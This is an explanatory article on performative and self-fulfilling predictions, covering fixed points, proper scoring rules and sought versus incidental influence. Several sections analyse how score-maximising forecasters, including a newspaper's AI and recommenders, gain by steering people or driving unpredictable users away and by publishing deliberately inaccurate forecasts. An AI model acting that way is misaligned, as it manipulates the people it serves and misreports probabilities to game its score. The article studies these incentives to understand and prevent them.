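# Sought and Incidental Self-Fulfilling Predictions in Deployed Forecasting Systems

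## How a published forecast can change its own outcome

A self-fulfilling prediction helps to bring about the event it predicts, and a self-defeating one helps to prevent it. Both happen because people act on forecasts. Depositors move their money, drivers pick another road, farmers plant a different crop, and these actions affect the result. Machine-learning researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes performative. Economists and sociologists have argued about such forecasts for about a century, and interest has grown again as lenders, police forces, hospitals and online platforms have handed much of their forecasting to software.

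Sometimes a person or training process selects a forecast or forecaster partly because of the forecast's effect on events. At other times the effect is a by-product of pursuing accuracy. The loop from forecast to outcome is the same in both cases, and simple algebra describes it fairly exactly.

### Private and public predictions

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private forecasts, which are kept secret and so do not affect events, from public predictions, which can alter their course. Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, counted a prediction as public, even if it was never published, once it was known to anyone who might be part of a causal chain affecting its accuracy. On this account, a prediction could affect itself only if those people had a plausible way to influence the event significantly;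 changing a vote or two in a national election was too little. Tomorrow's weather forecast therefore does not affect itself, however many people read it, because they cannot change the weather.

Whether a published forecast fulfills or defeats itself depends largely on whether its readers want to do the same as one another or the opposite. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a route are hermits, so a forecast of light traffic on one road tends to fill it. Depositors worried about their bank are trackers, because each wants to withdraw if the others are going to. Some forecasts can have either effect. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, describes how a high public probability for an election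 candidate can strengthen that candidate's lead or make supporters complacent.

A forecast can change its own outcome even if readers don't believe it or never see it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a platform whose model predicts that a visitor will like a certain video. The platform acts on the forecast by displaying the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it.

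### Morgenstern's objection and the replies of 1954

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought the problem was fatal to economic forecasting. In a 1928 thesis he argued that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that influenced the outcome, making the forecast invalid. A forecaster could allow for this reaction in advance, but the corrected forecast would provoke a new reaction, and so on. Morgenstern illustrated the regress with Sherlock Holmes fleeing by train from Moriarty. If Holmes heads for Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can work that out too, in which case Holmes should go to Dover after all.

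A published forecast can change the outcome and still be accurate. The *response function* f gives the true probability f(p) of an event after the forecaster publishes the probability p. A *fixed point* is a forecast that is accurate after publication, so that f(p) = p. The *influence slope* is the number of points by which the true probability changes when the published forecast rises by one point. It is positive where a higher forecast makes the event more likely and negative where it makes the event less likely.

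*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) revisits an old example from the philosophy of science in which an economist forecasts a wheat glut, growers believe the forecast and switch land to other uses, and the glut never comes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a glut is 80% if the economist publishes either nothing or a forecast of 0%, and each published percentage point lowers that chance by 0.6 points. The true probability after publishing p is then f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If the economist publishes 80%, the true chance falls to 32%. Publishing 32% instead would make it about 61%, publishing 61% would make it roughly 44%, and the next two corrections give 54% and 48%. This series of corrections, known as Morgenstern's regress, never ends, but it converges on 50%. Publishing 50% makes the true probability exactly 50%, so the forecast is accurate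 even though publishing it lowered the chance of a glut by 30 points.

Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing in the same year about voters who react to election forecasts, showed that some forecast will match the outcome it produces whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a drawing. In a square, the horizontal axis is the published forecast, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the probability that results. Forecast and result agree along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. An unbroken curve runs from the left edge, at height f(0), to the right edge, at height f(1), without leaving the square. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and finishes on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal at least once. The forecast at any such meeting point is a fixed point.

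Let g(p) = f(p) − p. Then g(0) is at least zero and g(1) is at most zero. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(p) = 0, and so f(p) = p, for some p in [0, 1]. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

So Morgenstern's general claim was false, but an accurate public forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Grunberg and Modigliani said, in a conclusion that Rochberg reproduces, that they had shown accurate public prediction to be possible only if accurate private prediction is possible, and that they had nothing to say about whether it is. Palacio-Vera adds that their forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast.

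The proof also requires the curve to be continuous. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a stylised epidemic in which it is not. Policy makers impose social distancing only if the published probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. There are few cases with distancing and many without it, so a forecast above 50% makes many cases impossible, and a forecast of 50% or less makes them certain. No forecast is accurate, because the curve jumps from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal.

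Harel thinks such discontinuities are common. In a town of ten voters, a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10%, newspapers round 42.8752% to 43%, and shoppers treat $39.99 and $40 as different kinds of price. The small-town example applies to forecasts of vote shares but not of the probability of winning, which can take any value even there. Rounding mostly reduces precision, since if the underlying response is smooth, the rounded number nearest a fixed point will be only slightly off. Thresholds that trigger a sudden change in behaviour are more serious, but even they only remove the guarantee that an accurate forecast exists. As Grunberg and Modigliani noted and Harel accepts, continuity is sufficient for one to exist but not necessary.

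*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) later showed, for a model of markets under uncertainty, that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. By contrast, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always achieve a kind of calibration, meaning that forecasts and outcomes agree on average across a chosen set of tests. This holds even if the response to forecasts is discontinuous, and the forecaster does not have to know the response beforehand, only to observe what happens after many forecasts.

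In the epidemic example, the forecaster could toss a coin each time to choose between 50% and 51%. Many cases would follow half the time and few the other half, so the average forecast, 50.5%, would be within half a point of the actual frequency. Yet every forecast would be wrong by about fifty points. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecaster can pass very demanding tests of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

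### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

The drawing exercise shows that a continuous curve meets the diagonal at least once. It may do so several times, and then more than one forecast would come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, have an example of this. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes the probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

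f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product on the right is the gap between the forecast and the truth. It vanishes when any one of its three brackets is zero, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. Some values in between:

| Published probability of a run | True probability after publication |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 90% |
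| 100% | 94.6% |

If a newspaper publishes a 30% chance of a bank run, it frightens readers too little to make a run that likely, so the forecast is too high. If it publishes 80%, it frightens them slightly more than that forecast requires, so the forecast is too low. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are each exactly right, in the sense that if the same situation came up many times, runs would follow in that proportion of cases. Since all three are accurate for the same bank, with the same depositors and the same state of knowledge, there is no single true probability of a run for the newspaper to discover before it publishes.

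The influence slope explains this. At the 10% forecast the slope is 0.4, so raising the newspaper's forecast by one point raises the true probability by 0.4 points. The slope is 0.64 at 90% and about 1.2 around 60%, where the readers' reaction amplifies any change in the forecast. Between two fixed points, the true probability rises by exactly as much as the forecast, so the average slope is one. Several accurate forecasts are therefore possible only if readers react strongly enough somewhere on the curve for the slope to reach one. The wheat growers' slope is negative throughout, so they can never have more than one accurate forecast.

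### Rewarding an honest forecaster

Anyone who pays a forecaster or trains a forecasting model needs a way to grade probabilities. The standard tool is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report gives a lower expected score. A common choice is the quadratic score, −(p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and all others score below 0.

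Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. A report of 70% incurs a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, which comes to 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Hedging at 50% also gives 0.25. More generally, if the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when the forecaster reports honestly. The second is the penalty for the event's uncertainty, which does not depend on p.

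That last statement contains the assumption. Boeken and colleagues trace an explicit version of it to a paper by John McCarthy from 1956, which took for granted that the forecaster could not influence the event. With rain this is safe. With the bank, q is no longer a fixed number, and f(p) has to take its place:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

Now both terms depend on the published number, so the proof that honesty gives the best score no longer holds. It also becomes a little unclear what counts as honest, since the forecaster's belief about the run depends on which forecast appears in the paper. Oesterheld and colleagues resolve this by calling a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes *given that the forecast has been published*, that is, if it is a fixed point.

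### When an accurate forecast is self-fulfilling

They also use "self-fulfilling" as another name for a fixed point. This is mathematically convenient but looser than the ordinary meaning. A weather forecast that matches the true chance of rain satisfies f(p) = p, but nobody would call it self-fulfilling.

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, give a stricter account with four elements. First, a person or an automated system has to treat the prediction as credible. Second, someone has to act on it. Third, the thing predicted has to be sensitive to that action. Fourth, the predicted outcome has to occur because of how the action affected it. The first three elements are enough for a prediction to affect its outcome, but self-defeating predictions have them too.

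An outcome can be sensitive to a forecast because of how people measure the outcome. If a police department sends extra patrols to an area because software has predicted a high crime rate there, the officers may record more crime even though residents behave exactly as before. If someone counted crimes independently of the patrols, the same prediction might defeat itself, because offenders who notice the patrols go elsewhere. So the response function depends on what the forecast is about, and it can rise for recorded crime while falling for actual crime.

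Three versions of a bank run show what the fourth element, the "because of", requires. Suppose the newspaper predicts a run on the bank and the run happens. In the first version, the bank was sound and would have stayed open if the newspaper had printed nothing. King and Mertens call this a transformative prophecy. In the second, readers start the run on Tuesday because of the article, but a leaked audit would have started one on Wednesday anyway. The article did not change whether there was a run, but it caused the one that took place, so King and Mertens count this "operative" case as self-fulfilling. (They compare it to a careless bonfire that burns down a forest shortly before lightning would have done so.) In the third, readers would have believed the article and rushed to withdraw their money, but the run was over before the paper reached them. King and Mertens call this prediction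 self-securing. It was true, but it is not a self-fulfilling prophecy because it played no part in what happened.

This departs from the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and required the original belief to be false. In the operative case, the belief that a run was coming was true all along and the article still caused the run, which makes Merton's condition awkward.

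The bank's response curve doesn't show any of this, because it covers every number the newspaper might print but not the case in which it prints nothing. Suppose the chance of a run is 10% without an article, and that publishing a forecast of either 10% or 90% makes the chance match the forecast. Both forecasts are then accurate, but publishing the second raises the chance of a run by 80 percentage points. Checking the forecasts against events would reveal nothing wrong with either, which is why King and Mertens describe the mistakes behind self-fulfilling prophecies as errors without error signals.

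## What makes the influence sought or incidental

Suppose two newspapers, the *Courier* and the *Herald*, both publish an accurate forecast of a 90% chance of a run on the same bank. The *Courier* reached 90% by correcting its forecast after each of many similar cases until it needed no further correction. The *Herald* knew that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published, and it rejected 60% because the outcome would be hard to predict. Depositors react to the two papers in the same way, so the response function is the same, and the papers differ only in why they published 90%.

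### Learning and steering

Training a machine-learning model means searching for the settings that give the lowest average error, or risk, on some data. The usual theory takes the data as given. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the original *Performative Prediction* paper, let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use, the *performative risk* is the model's risk on the data it brings about:

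PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest performative risk. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. For a single probability forecast under the quadratic score, the performative risk is the expected penalty from the bank example (squared error plus a penalty for uncertainty). The stable forecasts are the fixed points.

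A model can be optimal or stable without being both. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the coin lands heads 74% of the time when the published forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. The probability of heads under forecast p is therefore f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p. In the table, "present data" means tosses made under the 50% forecast.

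| New forecast | Chance of heads afterwards | Penalty on present data | Change caused by publication | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 78.8% | 0.1924 | −0.0230 | 0.1694 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.1960 | −0.0360 | 0.1600 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.2180 | −0.0640 | 0.1540 |

The 74% forecast fits the present data best. The 80% forecast is stable because it is exactly right once published. The optimal forecast is 90%, even though it is eight points too high. Publishing it moves the coin further from even odds, which makes each toss easier to predict, and this reduces the expected loss by more than the eight-point error adds.

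A model can be checked for stability with data from its own deployment. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking for optimality is harder, because it requires knowing how every other model would have performed on the data its own deployment would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data never contradict the model, although a better model may exist.

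The table's last three columns follow a formula. If φ is the model now in use, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, call this decomposition a tautology, since it only adds and subtracts the same quantity, but it is useful because it separates two ways to lower the error. The first is *learning*, which reduces Risk(θ, D(φ)), the error on present data, and can do so only by describing those data better. The second is *steering*, which reduces the bracket. The bracket compares the same model's error before and after its own deployment, so any improvement there must come from the data becoming easier to predict. A video platform can learn what its viewers like, and it can also steer by rewarding creators for making very similar videos, so that their audiences become more predictable.

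Publication lowers the penalty in every row of the table, including the 74% row. Somebody could have chosen 74% by counting old tosses, without knowing that the coin would respond to the forecast. So a drop in error after deployment doesn't show that anyone sought it. The size of the drop also depends on which forecast is taken as the starting point. If the 80% forecast is already in use and stays in use, the bracket is zero, even though that forecast keeps the coin's probability six points higher than a 50% forecast would.

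What matters is whether the bracket played a part in choosing the model. In *ex-ante* optimisation, as Hardt and colleagues use the term, a firm picks the model that does best on past data. In *ex-post* optimisation it picks the model with the lowest performative risk, and so counts the model's own effects. A firm can do this by modelling how people will react. It can also run randomised experiments or A/B tests, which try out different versions on different users, and keep the version that does best. Engineers who run an A/B test may never find out why one version won. If it won by making its users more predictable, the effect on users decided the selection all the same. (How much a firm can gain in this way depends on its power to change people's behaviour.)

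### A test for sought influence

A forecast's influence on an outcome is *sought* if removing that influence would have changed which forecast, or which forecaster, was selected. Otherwise it is *incidental*.

"Cut" here means leaving the outcome where the actual forecast put it and supposing that no other forecast would have moved it. It can't mean going back to a world in which nobody read the forecasts, because the data would have been different there and any competent forecaster would have given a different number. In the coin example, publishing 90% makes the chance of heads 82%. If that chance were fixed at 82% whatever anyone published, 82% would be the best-scoring forecast. The forecaster who maximised the score would no longer choose 90%, so the influence was sought. If the chance were fixed at 80% for the forecaster who published 80%, 80% would still be the best choice, so the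 influence was incidental.

When choosing between models, the equivalent test is to score them all on the same people's behaviour. If the model that won an A/B test loses this comparison, it won the A/B test because of its effect on users.

The test is closely related to work on the causal analysis of AI systems. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a similar comparison to define intention. In its example, a recommender algorithm that shows addictive content intentionally causes the user to watch if any other policy would have served the algorithm just as well had the user been certain to watch anyway. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. This definition is too broad to distinguish sought from incidental influence, because a forecaster who allows for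 readers' reactions only to make the forecast accurate would also adapt if readers reacted differently.

### Four states of an incentive

The test gives a yes or a no. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) offers a finer scale. Its example is a recommender whose designers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. If some kinds of user are harder to predict, the recommender could raise its accuracy by driving those users away.

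The incentive to drive those users away is *absent* if losing them would not improve accuracy, for instance because all users are equally predictable. It is *hidden* if losing them would improve accuracy but the training procedure would not produce the behaviour more often than chance, however much capacity and experience the learner had. A procedure based only on the current click has this property because it doesn't account for users who fail to come back. The incentive is *revealed* if, with enough capacity and experience, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually drives the users away.

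Machine learning engineers routinely hide incentives from models. For example, a model would score better on its final test if it memorised the answers, and engineers hide that incentive by keeping the test questions out of the training data.

Influence is sought only when the model pursues an incentive for it. Where the incentive is absent or hidden, the recommender may still drive people away by accident, and Krueger and colleagues note that hiding an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour. An incentive can also be revealed without being pursued, because the strategy is too hard to learn from the available data or because the model learns other strategies that bring easier gains. Such a model passes the test today, but a larger model with the same training might not. A change in the training procedure can also reveal a hidden incentive, as adding a layer of selection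 between learners did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

### Why a fixed point is weak evidence

Whether a forecaster seeks influence is separate from whether its forecast ends up at a fixed point. All four combinations occur, so a forecaster whose forecasts keep making themselves true is not necessarily seeking influence.

| | Ends at a fixed point | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Sought** | The *Herald* prefers 90% to 60% because a near-certain run is easier to call | A forecaster publishes 90% for the coin, which makes the chance of heads 82% |
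| **Incidental** | A hospital retrains a mortality model on deaths that its own forecasts helped to cause, until the two agree | A navigation service recommends a fast road and its users jam it |

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of the mortality model. Doctors who see a high predicted risk of death may withdraw life-saving treatment and move the patient to supportive care, and the patient then dies. If the hospital retrains the model on its own records, those deaths appear to confirm the predictions. Nobody chose the model because it shortens lives. The jammed road is an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, who point out that performative effects can occur without deliberate manipulation.

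A forecaster can reach a fixed point without looking for one. In the coin example, the first forecast is 50%, and each later forecast is the frequency of heads that followed the previous one. The next forecasts are 74%, 78.8% and 79.8%, approaching 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this procedure always settles at a fixed point if the absolute value of the influence slope stays below one everywhere. Each step passes the test for incidental influence because it only fits tosses that have already happened and treats their outcomes as given.

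Seeking influence usually leads a forecaster away from fixed points, which are forecasts that are accurate once people have responded to them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people respond, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows something similar for the forms of influence it models. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, reporting the true probability doesn't score best unless that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%, and penalties for detected misreporting don't change this. So if only one accurate forecast exists and a forecaster publishes it, that is, if anything, evidence against steering.

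The 50% exception applies to the wheat economist. A small shift away from 50% hardly changes how uncertain the harvest is, so the economist has nothing to gain from causing one. An economist who maximised the expected score and one who cared only about accuracy would both publish 50%, and no one could tell from the forecast alone which of them had written it.

### Hard cases

The economist who cares only about accuracy considers the growers' response at every step in reaching the 50% forecast, and the forecast has a large influence on the harvest. That influence is still incidental, because the economist would also publish 50% if the chance were fixed at 50% regardless of the forecast.

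Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, distinguish two kinds of incentive. A *response incentive* exists when the best decisions depend on some variable, and an *instrumental control incentive* exists when the decision-maker gains by influencing that variable. Influencing it only as a side effect doesn't count. The economist has to respond to the growers but gains nothing by changing the harvest. Everitt and colleagues also prove that a control incentive is possible wherever a causal path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the score. Such a path exists for every public forecaster graded on real events, so a diagram of the system can show that steering the outcome might improve the score, but not that the forecaster steers it.

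Only one forecast is accurate in the economist's case, but three are in the bank's, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one is published. If the *Courier* publishes 90% because its corrections happened to start from 70%, the influence is incidental. The *Herald* chose by expected score. All three forecasts have zero error, so their scores differ only in the penalty for uncertainty, which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. The *Herald* rejected 60% because of what would happen to the bank, which makes its influence sought.

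Yet the test as stated would clear the *Herald*. Fix the chance of a run at 90%, and 90% is still the best forecast. The trouble is that fixing the chance there makes the rival forecasts wrong, when in fact each would have been right. So where several forecasts are accurate, the test has to apply to the step that chose among them. Grade the three on error alone, and the *Herald* no longer has any reason to reject 60%. Its influence was sought. (The quadratic score is indifferent between 10% and 90%, so something else must have settled that part of the choice.)

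People are harder to judge than scoring rules. A television pundit who says that a bank is in trouble has a reputation at stake and knows that viewers may withdraw their money. She may not know whether she would have said the same if viewers could not affect the bank. Now suppose that she never thinks about her influence, but her station rehires pundits whose predictions come true, and some of hers came true because viewers acted on them. If she would have lost her job had the station judged her only on predictions of events that no pundit could affect, then the station selected her for her influence, perhaps without noticing, even though she did not seek influence when making any of her predictions.

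The same split appears when one party makes the forecasts and another releases them. For example, a newsroom might produce an honest forecast every morning, while the newspaper's owner, who has bet against the bank, prints only the alarming ones. The forecaster's influence is incidental, but the influence of the printed forecasts is sought, because the owner would have picked others if depositors ignored them. A platform is in much the same position if its engineers train every candidate model on past data and its managers then choose between them with an A/B test.

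The makers of a collision alarm want its crash forecasts to prove wrong, because the alarm is meant to make the driver brake. Nobody would install it if warnings had no effect on crashes, so the influence is sought at the level of deployment. It may be incidental at the level of training, since engineers could fit the warning model to records of past crashes without considering how drivers respond to warnings. Krueger and colleagues use the alarm to show that such effects can be desirable, since it changes its own data in a way that fits the goal of fewer collisions. Hospitals that use readmission forecasts to arrange follow-up care, and school districts that use graduation forecasts to direct help to struggling students, also want their worst forecasts to prove wrong.

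Calling an influence "sought" therefore describes it without judging whether it is good or bad. Fybish and Susnjak report two opposed views, both taken from Khosrowi. The mitigation view holds that forecasters should model people's reactions and correct for them, while the appraisal view holds that the influence can be a benefit. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the appraisal view may let values shape a model until it loses credibility, and the mitigation view may lose the good that a forecast can do. The alarm is a difficult case for the mitigation view, because to be accurate after drivers had reacted, it would have to warn them less strongly, and more of them would crash.

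The definition settles the cases of the pundit, the owner and the alarm once we specify whether the selection in question is the choice of a forecast, of a forecaster or of what to release. Other cases remain unclear even then. Suppose one version of a recommender wins an A/B test by a wide margin because it made users more predictable, but would also have won narrowly on past behaviour. Its influence helps explain the margin but did not change the winner. Under the test for sought influence, this is incidental, although "an effect that helps explain the selection" fairly describes it. A similar difficulty arises with the bank run that a leaked audit would have started a day later anyway.

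A forecaster may also choose a forecast because it has no influence. Krueger and colleagues distinguish systems with no incentive to change people's preferences from systems with an incentive to preserve them, and often prefer the former, because people should remain free to change their minds after hearing a good argument. Suppose an editor knows that the chance of a run is 10% without an article, and chooses a 10% forecast over a 90% one because it will leave that chance unchanged. The editor chose between the forecasts based on their effects, which is the mark of sought influence, yet the printed forecast does not change the chance of a run.

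## What a forecaster does when it maximises its expected score

The *Herald* chose among three accurate forecasts of a bank run by comparing their expected scores, and it did not consider inaccurate ones. A forecaster that only maximises its expected score has no reason to exclude inaccurate forecasts. If it knows the response function, it can calculate the expected score of every number it might publish, and the one with the highest expected score is usually inaccurate.

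### The stake that comes with a forecast

Under the quadratic score, a forecaster that has published 70% has a stake in the outcome, much as if it had placed a bet. Its penalty is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so it is 0.40 better off if the event happens. For a forecast of p, the stake is p² − (1 − p)², or 2p − 1, which rises from zero at 50% to 1 at 100%. Below 50% the stake is negative, and the forecaster is better off if the event doesn't happen.

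A weather forecaster has the same stake in tomorrow's rain but can do nothing about it. Where the outcome responds to the forecast, raising p slightly has two effects on the expected penalty. With the true probability held where it is, the penalty changes at the rate 2(p − f(p)), which is a cost if the forecast is already too high. But the true probability also moves, at the rate f′(p), the influence slope, and each unit of movement is worth 2p − 1 to the forecaster. At the best forecast, unless that is 0% or 100%, the two effects cancel:

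2(p − f(p)) = (2p − 1) f′(p).

Dividing by two gives

p − f(p) = (p − ½) f′(p).

(Calculus gives the same answer. The expected penalty multiplies out to p² + (1 − 2p) f(p), and its derivative is zero exactly when this equation holds.)

The left side is the forecaster's error, and the right side is the forecast's distance from 50% multiplied by the influence slope. When the slope is positive, the forecaster exaggerates by stating a probability further from 50% than the true one, and the exaggeration is proportional to the slope. The coin's optimal forecast of 90% fits this, since its eight-point error is a fifth of its 40-point distance from 50%.

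Now suppose a film's chance of making a profit is 56% plus a fifth of whatever probability an influential forecaster publishes, so that f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p. The accurate forecast is 70%. For the best-scoring forecast, the condition becomes

p − 0.56 − 0.2p = 0.2(p − 0.5),

which gives 0.6p = 0.46, or p ≈ 76.7%. The film's true chance is then 71.3%, so the forecast is 5.3 points too high. The expected penalty falls from 0.2100 to 0.2073: making the outcome slightly less uncertain saves 0.0055, and the error costs 0.0028. That is a gain of little more than 1%, and a forecaster with this much influence would need either a good model of its audience or a great many trials to find it.

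The incentive grows quickly with influence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* solves the case in which the true probability drifts towards the forecast along a straight line. If the accurate forecast is a, and the slope s is below ½, the best-scoring forecast is

a + s(a − ½)/(1 − 2s),

or 0% or 100% if the formula overshoots. For an event whose accurate forecast is 70%, a slope of 0.1 raises the best-scoring forecast to 72.5%, a slope of 0.3 raises it to 85%, and a slope of 0.375 or more raises it to 100%. Once the slope passes ½, the best-scoring forecast is always 0% or 100%, even if the only accurate one is 50%.

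Where a bold forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely, the forecaster understates the probability instead of exaggerating it. The same paper models an election in which a near-certain forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. Suppose the favourite has an 80% chance if the published forecast is 50%, and forecasts nearer to 0% or 100% move that chance towards 50%, so that f(p) = 0.8 − 1.2(p − 0.5)². The accurate forecast is about 73.4%. The best-scoring forecast is 68.1%, which understates the favourite's chance but raises it to 76.0%. As with the film, the outcome is more predictable than it would be under the accurate forecast.

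### A forecast of a certain bank run

With the bank's response function, the *Herald* can do better than 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues write the quadratic score as one minus twice the penalty, so higher is better, and the last column of the table uses their version.

| Published probability of a run | True probability | Penalty for error | Penalty for uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
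| 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.892 |

The best-scoring forecast is a 100% chance of a run. This is not a fixed point, because it makes a run only 94.6% likely, but its expected score is 0.892, compared with 0.82 for the accurate forecast of 10%. The two effects don't cancel at 100%, so the forecaster would go higher if it could. If the newspaper's owner allowed only forecasts below 50%, the best choice would be about 3%, which is also not a fixed point because the true chance would then be about 8%.

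A forecaster that exploits its influence may not pick a self-fulfilling forecast. The bank example shows that it may steer events and still publish an inaccurate number. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no earlier work on whether AI predictors have an incentive to report fixed points.

### Why accurate forecasts almost never score best

Replacing the quadratic score with another strictly proper scoring rule would not solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that, for any such rule and any forecast p\* strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a response function whose influence slope stays below one and for which p\* is the only accurate forecast, but another forecast scores better. This leaves open whether the bank and the film are unusual examples.

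The proof starts with an audience so suggestible that the event's probability always equals the published forecast, f(p) = p. Every forecast is then accurate, so the forecaster can choose purely by how predictable each one makes the outcome, and under a strictly proper rule some other forecast always has a higher expected score than p\*. The proof then makes the audience very slightly less suggestible, so that the true probability is a little closer to p\* than the forecast is. Only p\* is now accurate, but the other forecast is only slightly wrong and keeps most of its advantage. With f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, for example, the only accurate forecast is 50%, which has an expected penalty of 0.25. Publishing 100% makes the event 95% likely and reduces the expected penalty to 0.05.

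Theorem 2 confirms that such cases are rare. At a fixed point the error is zero, so a fixed point can score best only if the right side of the balance condition is also zero. Under the quadratic score, this requires the accurate forecast to be exactly 50% or the influence slope there to be exactly zero, and either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues make this precise by drawing a smooth response function at random from a distribution that doesn't favour any particular combination of value and slope. With probability one, no forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is both accurate and best-scoring. The result holds for all sufficiently smooth, strictly proper scoring rules, and for forecasts of more than two outcomes.

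The smoothness assumption matters because real audiences often respond to thresholds. Suppose depositors ignore any forecast below 80%, leaving the chance of a run at 30%, but panic at anything higher, raising it to 95%. Within each range, the slope is zero. Forecasts of 30% and 95% would both be perfectly accurate, but the forecaster chooses 95%, which scores better because a near-certain run is easier to predict. "Almost never" therefore applies to smooth response functions and doesn't measure how often such cases occur in the world.

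### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues also put a limit on how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. For a yes/no event it is

|p − f(p)| ≤ L_f L_G / γ.

L_f is the largest absolute value of the influence slope anywhere on the response curve. L_G and γ describe the scoring rule. G(p) is the expected score of a forecaster that reports p when the true probability is p. L_G is the steepest slope of G, the most the forecaster can gain per unit of change in the true probability. γ is the smallest curvature of G, and it measures how quickly the expected score falls as the report moves away from the true probability. More influence (a larger L_f) or a greater reward for predictability (a larger L_G) loosens the limit, and a heavier penalty for misstatement (a larger γ) tightens it.

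For the quadratic score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), so L_G is 1, γ is 2, and the error is at most half the steepest slope. If that slope is 0.2, the error can be as large as ten points, but only when the forecaster publishes 0% or 100%. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and its negative is the loss that developers minimise when they train language models. It has a tighter limit of about 0.22 times the slope. Under the logarithmic score, the film forecaster would publish 75.2% instead of 76.7%. It would also never publish 100% while there was any chance of a flop, because the penalty would be infinite.

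If L_f is below one, dividing the limit on the forecast's error by 1 − L_f gives a limit on the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the only accurate one. This second limit is of little use when the slope is close to one. Oesterheld and colleagues plot a response curve whose only fixed point is 80% and whose slope below that point is 0.97. If the forecaster publishes 0%, the event has a 2.4% chance of happening, and the expected quadratic penalty is 0.024, compared with 0.16 for the accurate forecast. Anyone who checked the forecasts would find an error of only 2.4 points, but that isn't evidence of a small effect, because the event would have been 80% likely under the accurate forecast.

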